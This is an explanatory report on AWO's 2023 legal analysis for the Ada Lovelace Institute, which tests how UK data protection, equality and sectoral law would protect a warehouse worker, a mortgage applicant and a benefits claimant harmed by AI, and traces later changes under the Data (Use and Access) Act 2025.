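# AWO's 2023 legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute on UK law and AI harms

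## What AWO was asked to test, and how

In a 2023 analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the law firm AWO examined how well UK law would protect people harmed by AI under the Government's plan to leave the technology to existing laws and regulators. AWO worked through three invented cases, set in a workplace, a mortgage application and the benefits system, and found significant gaps. Regulators would often fail to prevent the harm, and the people affected might never learn of it or might have no realistic way to get a remedy.

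The Ada Lovelace Institute published the findings in July 2023 in *Regulating AI in the UK*, a policy report that describes the commission and reproduces AWO's summary table. This account relies on that report.

### The firm and its client

AWO is a law firm and consultancy that specialises in data rights, the legal rights people hold over information about them. Its founders planned it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. According to *Introducing a new data rights agency*, by the philanthropic funder Luminate, Luminate paid for work on the business model and then gave the firm a start-up grant. In the other litigation that Luminate funded, organisations chose cases that could help them campaign or change the law. AWO would instead offer a service directly to people who thought they had a claim,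 and would also advise organisations on data protection.

Legal 500's *AWO* lists companies, NGOs, foundations, governments and individuals among the firm's clients. AWO brought a challenge to Meta's use of personal data for advertising on behalf of Tanya O'Carroll, who founded Amnesty International's technology programme (Chambers, *Data Protection & Information Law*, 2025). It has also advised the UK's data protection regulator on the risks of machine learning, according to its Chambers profile.

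The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London that studies data and AI, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. It makes recommendations to governments but has no official role in regulation. By 2023 ministers had taken up some of its earlier ideas, including central functions to help regulators deal with AI. The Institute supported some parts of the Government's plan and criticised others.

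### The Government's plan

That plan was the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a policy paper of 29 March 2023, usually known as the white paper. In it ministers declined to propose an AI law. They set out five principles and expected existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness: a system should work securely and reliably throughout its life
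- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should receive suitable information about when and how an organisation uses AI, and about how the system reaches its decisions
- fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly
- accountability and governance: someone should clearly answer for the system at each stage
- contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to contest a harmful outcome

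The principles were non-statutory, so regulators had no legal obligation to follow them. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed. They said they would drop the idea if the framework worked without it.

The "central functions" were support work inside government. Officials would monitor how the framework performed, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look ahead for new ones. They would also help firms to trial products, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules. The Government did not plan a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and conflict with the work of expert bodies.

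The UK Government stated under the fifth principle that its approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage", so a person harmed by AI would have to rely on existing law. Ministers called that law a complex patchwork, accepted that some risks fall between regulators' remits, and asked the public whether current routes to redress were adequate. They assumed that existing law and regulators, with principles and better coordination, would suffice for the time being, and that legislation could follow if monitoring exposed a need.

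The academic article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* makes a reasonable case for a sector-led approach, arguing that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and that regulators can revise guidance faster than Parliament can revise a statute. But it also points out that the white paper gave regulators no new enforcement powers and was vague about the resources for the central functions, and that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation behind it.

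The Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued in *Hurt first, fix later* that the framework would inherit the gaps in existing regulation. Computer Weekly reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), one of the regulators on which the plan depended, complained of unfunded new responsibilities and a patchwork of redress mechanisms. These were general criticisms, and the Government had conceded part of them. AWO followed particular cases through the law to see where protection failed. In February 2026 the Government still relied on the existing framework, and Computer Weekly (2026) counted at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI and none dedicated to it.

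### The law on which the plan relied

The analysis involves both cross-cutting law, which applies in every sector, and sectoral law, which governs a single field, such as financial services. The main cross-cutting laws are the UK GDPR and the Equality Act 2010.

The UK GDPR is the general data protection law that the UK kept after leaving the European Union. It applies whenever an organisation handles personal data, so it covers most AI systems that assess or manage people. The organisation needs a lawful basis for using the data, must use it fairly and must tell people what it is doing. In 2023 it also had to assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these duties and can fine organisations that break them, but it cannot award compensation. A person who wants compensation has to bring a civil claim in court.

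In 2023, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The standard example is a lender whose software refuses loans without any human involvement. There were a few exceptions, such as when the person had given explicit consent. The word "solely" limited the protection a good deal, because the prohibition did not cover tools that advised a manager or official who then made a real decision.

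The Equality Act forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, disability and age. This includes indirect discrimination, where an organisation applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disadvantages one group without good justification. Bias in AI systems usually takes this form, since a system may rely on information correlated with race without ever recording race itself. The EHRC enforces the Act, and individuals can bring their own claims, in an employment tribunal for work matters and in the ordinary courts for others. The Act gives little protection against a system that treats everyone equally badly.

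Sectoral law can add a great deal to this or nothing, depending on the sector. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes detailed rules for financial firms, supervises them and has strong enforcement powers. A dissatisfied customer can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints for free and without a court case. Workers have statutory rights over matters such as dismissal and pay, but no equivalent regulator oversees employers' conduct as a whole. Much central government work, including the administration of benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), also has no such regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that it was unclear who would apply the five principles in fields like these.

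### The commission and its five questions

The Institute commissioned AWO after the Government had published both the white paper and a revised version of the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, the 2023 data bill. It chose three scenarios in which AI could cause harm that nobody intended:

- an employer uses an AI system to manage shifts
- a lender uses an AI system to analyse biometric data, which means measurements of the body such as the face, voice or gait, as part of a mortgage application
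- the DWP offers benefits applicants advice from a chatbot that runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks

The Government's white paper had also used fictional cases, but some of the most developed were about businesses. One described a recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist candidates, and another described an insurer that had delayed a new product because it could not work out which rules applied. In both, joint guidance from regulators makes compliance easier. AWO instead looked at AI from the position of workers, borrowers and claimants.

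Because the law was about to change, the Institute also told AWO to assume that the Government would implement the white paper and that Parliament would pass the 2023 data bill as drafted. The white paper made little difference to an individual's legal position, because its principles created no rights. The bill would have made more difference by lifting the Article 22 prohibition for many types of automated decision and requiring safeguards in its place, such as a way to contest the outcome. It would also have removed the duty to carry out impact assessments and limited most other accountability duties to high-risk processing. The Institute thought these changes would reduce protection.

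AWO then put five questions to each scenario:

1. Does the law require the organisation to consider anything before it uses the system?
2. Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements?
3. Could the individual find out about the harm and gather evidence of it?
4. Does the individual have a legal right to redress?
5. Is it practical for the individual to use that right?

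Legal duties and their enforcement are ex ante protection, meaning they apply before a system causes harm. Once harm has happened, people need ex post protection, which consists of discovery, a right to redress and a practical way to use that right.

A lawyer could describe a person's rights by answering only the questions about duties and rights to redress. The other questions concern what happens in practice, and a failure on any of them can leave a good right worthless. Suppose a lender's system marks down applicants for a facial feature that is more common in one ethnic group. The Equality Act probably gives those applicants a claim, but they are unlikely to get a remedy, because a refusal letter probably won't reveal what the system measured and they can't see how other applicants fared. A worker who knows that software has mishandled her personal data also has legal rights, but she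 is unlikely to get a remedy if going to court would cost more than she lost.

The failures also make one another worse. Regulators learn of breaches partly from complaints, so harm that nobody discovers tends to escape enforcement too. AWO concluded that the ICO and the EHRC could not reliably protect people, partly because they had limited powers, limited resources and poor sources of information.

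AWO's lawyers have described the same test in other settings. In Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* (2023), Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the firm, said that effective protection requires regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and "realistic avenues for those rights to be enforced". Ravi Naik, a co-founder of AWO, put more weight on discovery in his evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, published in the transcript *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He named accountability, transparency and redress as his model, and asked how a regulator could properly scrutinise a system used in welfare without simply deferring to it.

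Each answer in AWO's table is a short rating, from "good" or "practical" down to "poor" or "very unlikely", with a sentence or two of reasons. The table has no overall score for a scenario. That seems right, because an excellent right to compensation does not help a victim who cannot detect the harm.

### Limits of the method

Three cases are enough to show that gaps exist, but not how common they are among the AI systems in use. In all three, an organisation uses AI on people it employs or serves. None covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video, or physical products such as driverless cars, where other bodies of law apply.

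The UK GDPR applies to all three scenarios, but only the mortgage lender answers to a strong sectoral regulator. A better result in the mortgage case therefore suggests how much such a regulator adds, though the comparison is rough because the technology and the harm also differ.

The ratings are lawyers' judgements. Another lawyer can check the statute to see whether a duty exists, but informed people could disagree about whether a regulator is likely to act on it, since that depends on budgets and habits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AWO's client, chose the cases because AI could do harm in them. AWO had already published its own study of the data bill in September 2022, which Legal Action Group's *New data legislation will weaken our rights* cites for an estimate that even basic breaches of data rights might take up to 20 months to resolve. This background doesn't make the reasoning wrong,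 but it is a reason to read the explanations in the table as well as the ratings.

AWO had to assume that the bill would become law, but Parliament never passed it. The bill fell at the dissolution before the 2024 election, according to Solicitors Journal's *The UK's next government must do more to protect its citizens' data*. A different statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, later revised Article 22, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK*. AWO's table gives only one rating for each question and does not separately rate the law without the bill, yet the Ada Lovelace Institute presented the analysis as evidence about existing legislation. That is reasonable for the cost of going to court and the ICO's resources, which did not depend on the bill. The analysis is a less reliable guide to existing law on automated decisions, because the law in force in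 2023 was stricter than the law AWO had to assume.

The analysis has no legal force. A court would decide a real case on its own facts after hearing from the employer, the lender or the department, but nobody argued their side in AWO's three scenarios.

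## What the analysis found in three scenarios

AWO found the strongest protection in the mortgage case, where a powerful financial regulator and a free ombudsman add to the general law. The worker had the least practical route to a remedy, and the benefits claimant had the weakest protection before any harm occurred. All three people would struggle to find out what had gone wrong.

### The shift-management tool

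Suppose software begins to split a warehouse worker's shifts, change them at a day's notice and give her fewer hours in some weeks. AWO gave a rating of "limited" to the legal duties her employer has before introducing such a tool. Neither the UK GDPR nor the Equality Act fundamentally prevents the employer from using it, and together they don't cover all of the possible harm.

Equality law is also stricter than data protection law. An impact assessment under data protection law requires an employer to consider and reduce the risk of discrimination, but not to eliminate it, according to Wired-Gov's *Six things to consider when using algorithms for employment decisions*. The ICO warns in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

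Article 22 exempted decisions that were necessary for a contract, which could limit its protection for workers who lost shifts, even though such a loss can seriously affect someone's income. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, expected employers to routinely argue that automated processing was necessary for the employment contract (TUC, 2023).

AWO thought it "unlikely" that a regulator would prevent the harm. No regulator is dedicated to employers' conduct, so the worker depends on the ICO and the EHRC.

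Her chances of discovering and proving the harm were "low/medium". She can see her own rota, but she can't easily see why the software changed it or how it treated her colleagues. The Employment Rights Act 1996 helps a little, because it entitles workers to an itemised pay statement, which must show the hours worked if pay varies with them. Her payslips could therefore prove that her hours fell, but not why.

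AWO rated the worker's right to redress as "medium" because the law gives her a claim for only some harms. She can seek compensation if the employer broke data protection law and bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act. An employee who loses her job may also have a claim under the Employment Rights Act. None of these claims covers a general decline in working conditions.

In 2023 British workers had no general right to a predictable or convenient rota, and many contracts let the employer decide who works when. Working-time rules limit hours and guarantee rest, but a rota can comply with them and still make it impossible to arrange childcare or keep a second job. If the software treats all staff this way and the employer handles their data lawfully, nobody has a discrimination or data protection claim. An employee could resign and argue that the employer had in effect dismissed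 her, but she would have to give up the job first and then prove a serious breach of contract.

AWO judged even the claims that do exist "impractical" to use. She would have to bring a data protection claim in the civil courts. Employment tribunals charge no fee, but she could use them only for claims under employment and equality law, which have their own conditions. For a discrimination claim, she must connect her treatment to one of the nine protected characteristics. Everyone has some of these, such as age and sex, so the difficulty is usually in proving the connection.

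Claims under the Employment Rights Act often depend on employment status. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that only employees have the right not to be unfairly dismissed, and that some of the Act's protections depend on length of service. In 2023, an employee normally needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. Casual and agency staff often lack employee status, even though employers can usually change their hours more easily than anyone else's. Civil society experts told an Ada Lovelace Institute workshop that underfunded courts and tribunals had built up backlogs, which often put remedies beyond the public's reach.

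### The mortgage application

Imagine that the lender's biometric software scores a recorded interview for signs of reliability and marks down a man whose illness affects his speech.

AWO rated the advance duties on the lender as "medium", the highest rating for this question in any of the three cases. The Equality Act protects the applicant if his illness counts as a disability. The UK GDPR also applies, but its special protection for biometric data covers only data used to identify someone. That protection may not apply to a lender that uses his voice to judge his character.

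FCA rules go further, requiring a mortgage lender to assess from income and spending whether the customer can afford the loan, and to treat customers fairly. Since 31 July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A lender would struggle to justify scoring tone of voice under these rules, and AWO thought the law as a whole might not permit the tool in the form described.

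AWO also rated the likelihood that a regulator would prevent the harm as "medium". It had reason to think the FCA more effective than the ICO or the EHRC, because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. A lender needs the FCA's permission to offer ordinary home loans. The FCA can restrict or withdraw that permission, impose unlimited fines and order the lender to compensate customers.

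The FCA can also learn of problems through super-complaints. Consumer bodies that the Treasury has designated, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can tell the FCA that a feature of a financial market is significantly harming consumers, and the FCA must respond within 90 days. The applicant need not start the process or even know that the lender has harmed him, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

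"Medium" still leaves considerable doubt. According to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, financial regulators have consistently said that existing rules adequately protect customers. A House of Commons committee has been less confident, as the title of A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* indicates.

AWO rated the applicant's chance of discovering the harm as "poor", because the algorithm's logic is so opaque. He learns that the lender has refused him, but he may well blame his income or credit record. If something prompted him to, he could use his data rights to ask for the information the lender holds about him. He might get the recording and a score, but probably not an explanation of how the software derived the score from the recording.

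His right to redress is "good", since he can rely on FCA rules as well as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. It is also "practical", because of the Financial Ombudsman Service. He complains to the lender first. If the lender rejects his complaint or takes more than eight weeks, he can go to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can order the lender to pay compensation. If he accepts the decision, it binds the lender. The Ombudsman can also require the lender to hand over information, so he can complain on a suspicion of unfair treatment, without a full technical case.

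The Institute's table describes this service as free of charge "with need for legal representation". "With" is apparently a slip for "without", because customers do not need a lawyer to use the Ombudsman, and needing one would seem inconsistent with the rating.

### The benefits chatbot

The DWP's chatbot runs on a foundation model, which can give wrong answers that sound fluent and confident. No sectoral regulator oversees its advice.

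Ruth, an invented claimant, lives in England, earns £110 a week from a part-time job and spends 35 hours a week caring for her disabled father. In 2023 she asks the chatbot about Carer's Allowance, a benefit then worth £76.75 a week. It tells her that people with jobs cannot claim. The rules actually let her earn up to £139 a week, and she meets the other conditions. She believes the chatbot and does not apply. Ten months later an adviser at a local charity tells her the correct rule. She applies at once, but the DWP can backdate the benefit by only three months, so she loses about 30 weeks of payments, or about £2,300.

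AWO gave a "low" rating to the DWP's legal duties before launching such a chatbot. The UK GDPR probably does not rule the tool out. It requires the DWP to keep personal data accurate, but a false statement about the rules of a benefit may not count as Ruth's personal data. The restrictions on automated decisions probably don't help her either, because the chatbot gave advice and Ruth decided not to claim. The Government has issued further guidance for public bodies that use AI, but the guidance does not bind the DWP, and nobody monitors whether departments follow it.

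AWO considered it "very unlikely" that a regulator would have stepped in before Ruth used the chatbot. Only the ICO could have done so, and AWO noted that the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial of issuing them more reprimands and fewer fines. AWO thought the approach arguably gave public bodies less incentive to comply, although there is a reasonable argument for it, since a fine on a department comes out of public money.

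Ruth's chance of discovering the error was "poor". The transparency rules in the UK GDPR do not require the DWP to explain an automated decision when a person receives it, and any fuller explanation depends on the non-binding guidance. Ruth found out only because she happened to speak to an adviser. If she kept no copy of the conversation, she would also have to hope that the DWP had stored one.

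Secrecy about the department's actual systems adds to the problem. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes DWP tools that flag claims for fraud checks and reports that the public does not know how much the department has automated. More than 30 civil society organisations had complained about this lack of transparency.

AWO rated the right to redress as "medium". Claimants can challenge benefit decisions, first by asking the DWP to reconsider and then by appealing to an independent tribunal, which charges no fee. This works well for someone whose claim the DWP has wrongly refused, but it helps Ruth much less because for most of the ten months she had no decision to appeal against. A tribunal could check whether the DWP had applied the three-month limit correctly, but it could not waive the limit on the grounds that a chatbot had misled her.

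Her better hope is the DWP's scheme for maladministration, which means poor administration, such as wrong advice or long delay. The department can make special payments under the scheme to people its mistakes have harmed, so it could pay Ruth the £2,300. But the scheme is voluntary, so she has no legal right to the money, and AWO warned that it might not fully compensate consequential losses. For example, if Ruth had fallen behind with her rent because the benefit was missing, she might not recover the extra costs.

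AWO nevertheless considered her remedies "practical". She does not need a lawyer to complain to the DWP or to take the complaint further. If the DWP rejects it, she can ask the Independent Case Examiner for a free review, and then ask her MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

That rating is fair for access but too favourable for results, because the Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. In December 2024 ministers refused to pay the compensation it had recommended for women whom the DWP had told too late about changes to their State Pension age.

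Ruth could in theory seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. She would normally have to bring the claim within three months, and the court rarely awards damages. The charity Public Law Project said in its *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) that judicial review was having little practical effect against AI. It suggested a specialist regulator for public authorities' use of AI, with a forum for complaints.

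### The ratings compared

| | Shift-management tool | Biometric mortgage assessment | DWP chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties in advance | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Prevention by a regulator | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Discovery and evidence | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Practical to enforce | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

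The mortgage applicant does best on duties, prevention and the right to redress, mostly because of sectoral law. Without the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service, he would depend on the same two general laws and the same two regulators as the worker. AWO rated redress "practical" in two cases because free complaint schemes were available. The worker has no ombudsman, and AWO rated her case "impractical".

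Discovery is rated poorly almost everywhere, and the worker's "low/medium" is the best rating. She notices when her shifts change, but the mortgage applicant and Ruth have no obvious sign that anything is wrong. The mortgage applicant could therefore have an excellent remedy and never use it, so the FCA's ability to examine a lender on its own initiative may protect him more than his right to compensation does.

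### Why the ICO and the EHRC fall short

AWO's doubts about the ICO and the EHRC matter most for workers and claimants, who have no equivalent of the FCA. AWO noted that the two regulators have limited powers, resources and information, but also said they "have not always made full use of the powers they have."

Limited powers are a more serious problem for the EHRC, which can investigate organisations and take them to court but cannot fine them. The ICO can demand information, order an organisation to stop using data and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its bigger problem is the size of its job, because almost every organisation in the country handles personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute said proactive enforcement was rare partly because the ICO's budget was too small for its remit.

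Figures from the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for stronger data protection, support AWO's criticism of how the ICO used its powers. In 2021–22 the ICO issued no enforcement notices and four fines under the UK GDPR, worth £183,000 in total. All four fines concerned data security, and none was for using an unfair or unexplained system to judge people, which is the kind of harm in AWO's scenarios. Fines are an incomplete measure, since a regulator can also change behaviour through advice and warnings, but this record would have given an employer little reason to fear a penalty over a shift-management tool.

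Regulators' lack of information is the hardest of the three problems to fix with money alone. The FCA knows which firms it supervises, and those firms have to report to it. Employers, by contrast, had no general duty to tell the ICO or the EHRC that they were using AI to manage staff, so both regulators relied heavily on complaints.

### The case for enforcing existing law

The legal academics Elena Abrusci and Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott took a more favourable view of existing law in *AI: we may not need a new human right*, published in The Conversation on 10 October 2023. Responding to calls for a new human right not to be subject to automated decisions, they argued that data protection, non-discrimination and human rights laws already protect people, and that governments should concentrate on implementing these laws properly. They did not discuss AWO's analysis.

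They argue partly that legislators need years to negotiate a new law, and that lawyers may need decades more to settle what it means in practice. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (2023), a fuller version published five days earlier, they added that the technology might have changed by then and that new rules might duplicate existing ones. Complex regulation can also hurt small firms more than large ones and so strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

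Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott did not think existing law was working well. They warned that it could have little practical effect without enforcement, and they wanted mandatory impact assessments, human supervision of automated systems and proper complaints processes. They also wanted a competent and well-funded oversight body, possibly a public one. AWO would have little reason to object, since its analysis found weak regulators and remedies people could not use.

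The two academics differ from AWO over whether existing rights are broad enough. The mortgage case supports the academics, because the law is already fairly strong and the applicant mainly needs someone to inspect the lender. The chatbot case only partly supports them. More money for the ICO would not make the guidance on public sector AI binding, and Parliament would probably have to legislate to create some of the mandatory procedures they propose. The 2023 data bill would instead have loosened the requirements for impact assessments.

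The worker's case is the most difficult for Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott's argument. If her employer has handled her data lawfully and has not discriminated, even a perfectly funded regulator would have no breach to act on. They suggested that employers should involve staff in designing the systems that monitor them, so that the software allows for ordinary needs such as eating and resting. That could well produce a better rota, but British law gave her no general right to take part.

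In *The AI emperor has no clothes*, McDougall (2025) made the stronger claim that most of the problems people attribute to AI are older than the technology and that existing legislation therefore covers them. He is right that many of the problems are old, as human managers could always draw up bad rotas. But the law offered little remedy for those either, and software lets an employer impose them on far more people at once.

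## How the Ada Lovelace Institute used the findings, and what the Government did

The Ada Lovelace Institute used AWO's analysis as its main legal evidence that the Government's plan would leave people in some sectors poorly protected. Ministers later gave regulators a little extra money, and some of the changes to data protection law that the Institute opposed never happened. But Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions, and the Government did not adopt the Institute's proposal for an AI ombudsman.

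### From the analysis to the recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK* on 18 July 2023, about four weeks after the Government's consultation on the white paper closed. The report set three tests for the Government's plan. The first was coverage, meaning whether the five principles would apply across the whole economy. The second was capability, meaning whether regulators, trade unions, consumer groups and others had the powers, money and expertise to make the principles work. The third was urgency. The Government expected a first version of its framework by mid-2024, and the Institute feared that organisations would already have built risky new models into everyday services by then.

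AWO's work matters most for coverage, because it showed how little protection remains where no strong sectoral regulator adds to the general law. The Institute argued that these gaps exist because the areas where Britain has built up regulators only partly overlap with those where AI is risky. It named recruitment, employment, education, policing, benefits, tax fraud detection and retail as areas with patchy oversight or none. Of these areas, AWO had examined only employment and benefits, so the claims about the others depend on the Institute's own research.

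The Institute based the capability test partly on AWO's doubts about the ICO and the EHRC, and partly on its own earlier work. It used little of AWO's analysis in the urgency test. The Institute also held two expert roundtables and used a national survey, in which 59% of people said clear procedures for appealing AI decisions to a human would make them more comfortable with the technology.

The Institute made 18 recommendations and thought the first four could together achieve a "minimum viable standard of protection" for people harmed by AI. Those four and the ninth, which concerns regulators' funding, follow most directly from AWO's findings.

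### The two data bills

AWO had found that, apart from the Equality Act, the UK GDPR was often the only law that applied before an AI system caused harm. The Institute therefore urged the Government to rethink the 2023 data bill. It objected that the bill would loosen the rules on automated decisions, cut accountability duties, and make it harder for the ICO to issue guidance independently of ministers.

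Matt Davies, who led the Institute's work on UK public policy, said the bill would move the burden of proof from the organisation to the individual, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI 'light touch' will cause weighty issues*. This overstates the legal change, because organisations would still have had a duty to provide safeguards. But he had a point about the practical effect, because a right to contest a decision, unlike a ban, helps only people who know about the decision and have the time to challenge it.

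After the bill fell at the 2024 election, the new Labour government introduced a replacement that October. It became law on 19 June 2025 after a long dispute between the Commons and the Lords, mostly about AI companies' use of copyright works. The Government said the law would simplify the rules for organisations and encourage innovation while keeping data protection standards high, and the Information Commissioner broadly supported it (Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data (Use and Access) Act*).

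The 2025 data act left out the earlier bill's cuts to impact assessments and other accountability duties, which the Institute had singled out in its first recommendation. Employers and lenders therefore still have to assess the risks of a high-risk system before using it. But ministers of both parties wanted much the same change to the rules on automated decisions, and the Institute did not get what it wanted on those rules.

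### Old and new rules on automated decisions

Under the old Article 22, an organisation could fully automate a significant decision only if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented, according to the text in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*.

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs to fit within one of the exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must have safeguards that:

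- give people information about the significant automated decisions it has made about them
- let them make representations about a decision
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She notes that the new rules do not apply retroactively.

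Some of these safeguards already existed. Under the old law, an organisation that relied on a contract or on consent had to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The main change is that organisations no longer have to justify automating the decision.

Parliament kept the stricter approach for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may base a significant automated decision even partly on such data only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law, and the use of the data also serves a substantial public interest.

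The Act also defines a "solely" automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Ministers can make regulations that set out what counts as meaningful or add to the safeguards. These regulations could tighten or loosen the rules, and both Houses must approve them.

The Public Law Project objected that the bill took away an existing right for every decision that did not use special category data. It also thought Parliament might miss a chance to improve the safeguards (Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*). One critic told the Big Issue that organisations might now judge people by their postcodes, accents or apparent emotions. The Government replied that the change was measured and that meaningful human oversight would continue. Oversight does continue, but it is weaker than before, because a human may now become involved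 only after the decision, and only if the person asks.

### What the new rules would mean for AWO's scenarios

AWO's scenarios are older than these rules, so the rules' effect on the warehouse worker and the mortgage applicant has to be inferred. The best evidence, apart from the Act itself, is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making).

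The draft includes an example close to the worker's case, in which software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets a rate of pay for each shift, and nobody reviews the result. The ICO considers this a significant automated decision. A tool that cuts a worker's hours based on her predicted productivity probably counts too, because it affects her income. If the tool only moves a shift by an hour, the effect may be too small to count.

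The employer might also avoid the safeguards if its software only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, because in the ICO's view such software does not make a decision. This might exempt a program that hands out shifts strictly by seniority, even if the resulting rota is terrible, but probably not one that evaluates each worker.

A manager's approval would not necessarily take the tool outside the rules either. For that, the manager must be able to understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, so approving 200 rotas with one click is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement.

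If the safeguards apply, the worker can ask a person to review her rota. But that person may confirm it, because the Act sets no standard for a fair rota. The employer also no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the employment contract, so the worker can't challenge the tool on that ground.

For the mortgage applicant, much depends on whether the lender uses special category data. Under the test in the ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024), comparing his face with a passport photograph to confirm his identity would count as using such data, but scoring his voice for reliability probably would not.

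The same recording could still be special category data if the lender meant to infer his health or ethnicity from it. In AWO's example, the lender wants to judge his reliability and his illness lowers the score by accident, so the stricter rule probably doesn't protect him. This is odd, because a lender that set out to detect illness would face tighter limits than one whose software penalised illness unnoticed. The Equality Act partly makes up for this by covering unintentional indirect discrimination.

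The ordinary safeguards would almost certainly apply to the mortgage tool, since the ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. The lender would have to tell the applicant about the automated decision and let him contest it. The 2025 data act did not change the FCA's rules or the Financial Ombudsman Service, so both would still protect him.

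The new duty to provide information could help with discovery, which AWO rated poorly in almost every case. But the Government's explanatory notes to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allow organisations to use general notices instead of personal ones. The applicant might learn from a sentence on a website that software makes lending decisions, but not that it had scored his voice.

None of this would help Ruth, the benefits claimant, because the DWP's chatbot only advised her. *Humans in the lead* (2026), published by LOTI, London's local government innovation body, with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that UK data protection law has no concept of AI as such and that decision-making is only one use of AI.

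Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO will have to consider it in enforcement, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code would therefore have more force than the public sector guidance that AWO criticised. The ICO's separate draft guidance was still not final in August 2026.

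### Rights and an AI ombudsman

AWO had found that some harms gave people no legal claim and others gave them a claim they could not afford to pursue. The Institute's second recommendation was to review the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and then create new rights where necessary. The third was to publish a single statement of the rights people already have when organisations use AI on them. The fourth was to explore an AI ombudsman.

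The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the ombudsman to help people in sectors with no formal way to resolve a complaint. A worker, consumer or citizen could go to one place without first working out which law applied. The ombudsman would help resolve the complaint or direct the person to the right regulator. It would also report to the Government on the harms people were experiencing, which might give the ICO and the EHRC some of the information they lacked. The Institute suggested starting with a fairly low-cost pilot.

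This would help the warehouse worker most. It would help the mortgage applicant less, as he can already go to an ombudsman but may never suspect he has anything to complain about.

The Institute also did not specify whether the ombudsman could order compensation, as the Financial Ombudsman can, or only recommend it, as the Parliamentary Ombudsman does, or what standard the ombudsman would apply. An ombudsman that could uphold only legal claims could not help a worker whose employer had broken no law. The Institute wrote of a mandate to "represent the individual", but ombudsmen are normally impartial, and an employer would have good reason to object to one that acted as both advocate and judge.

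The Government did not adopt the proposal for an ombudsman. The Institute complained in 2023 that ministers planned advice services and trial schemes for businesses but nothing similar for the public, and that difference remains. Several regulators, including the ICO and the FCA, have since run a joint advice service for firms developing AI, and the ICO offers quick answers to start-ups.

In February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example of what this means for an individual. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. He struggled to find a way to resolve this outside court, and he could not have afforded a case without the EHRC's support.

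The ICO's forthcoming code is the closest thing to the statement of rights. The ICO's plans for AI are partly meant to help the public, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. But William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, described the code to the committee mainly as practical help for innovators and developers who want to comply.

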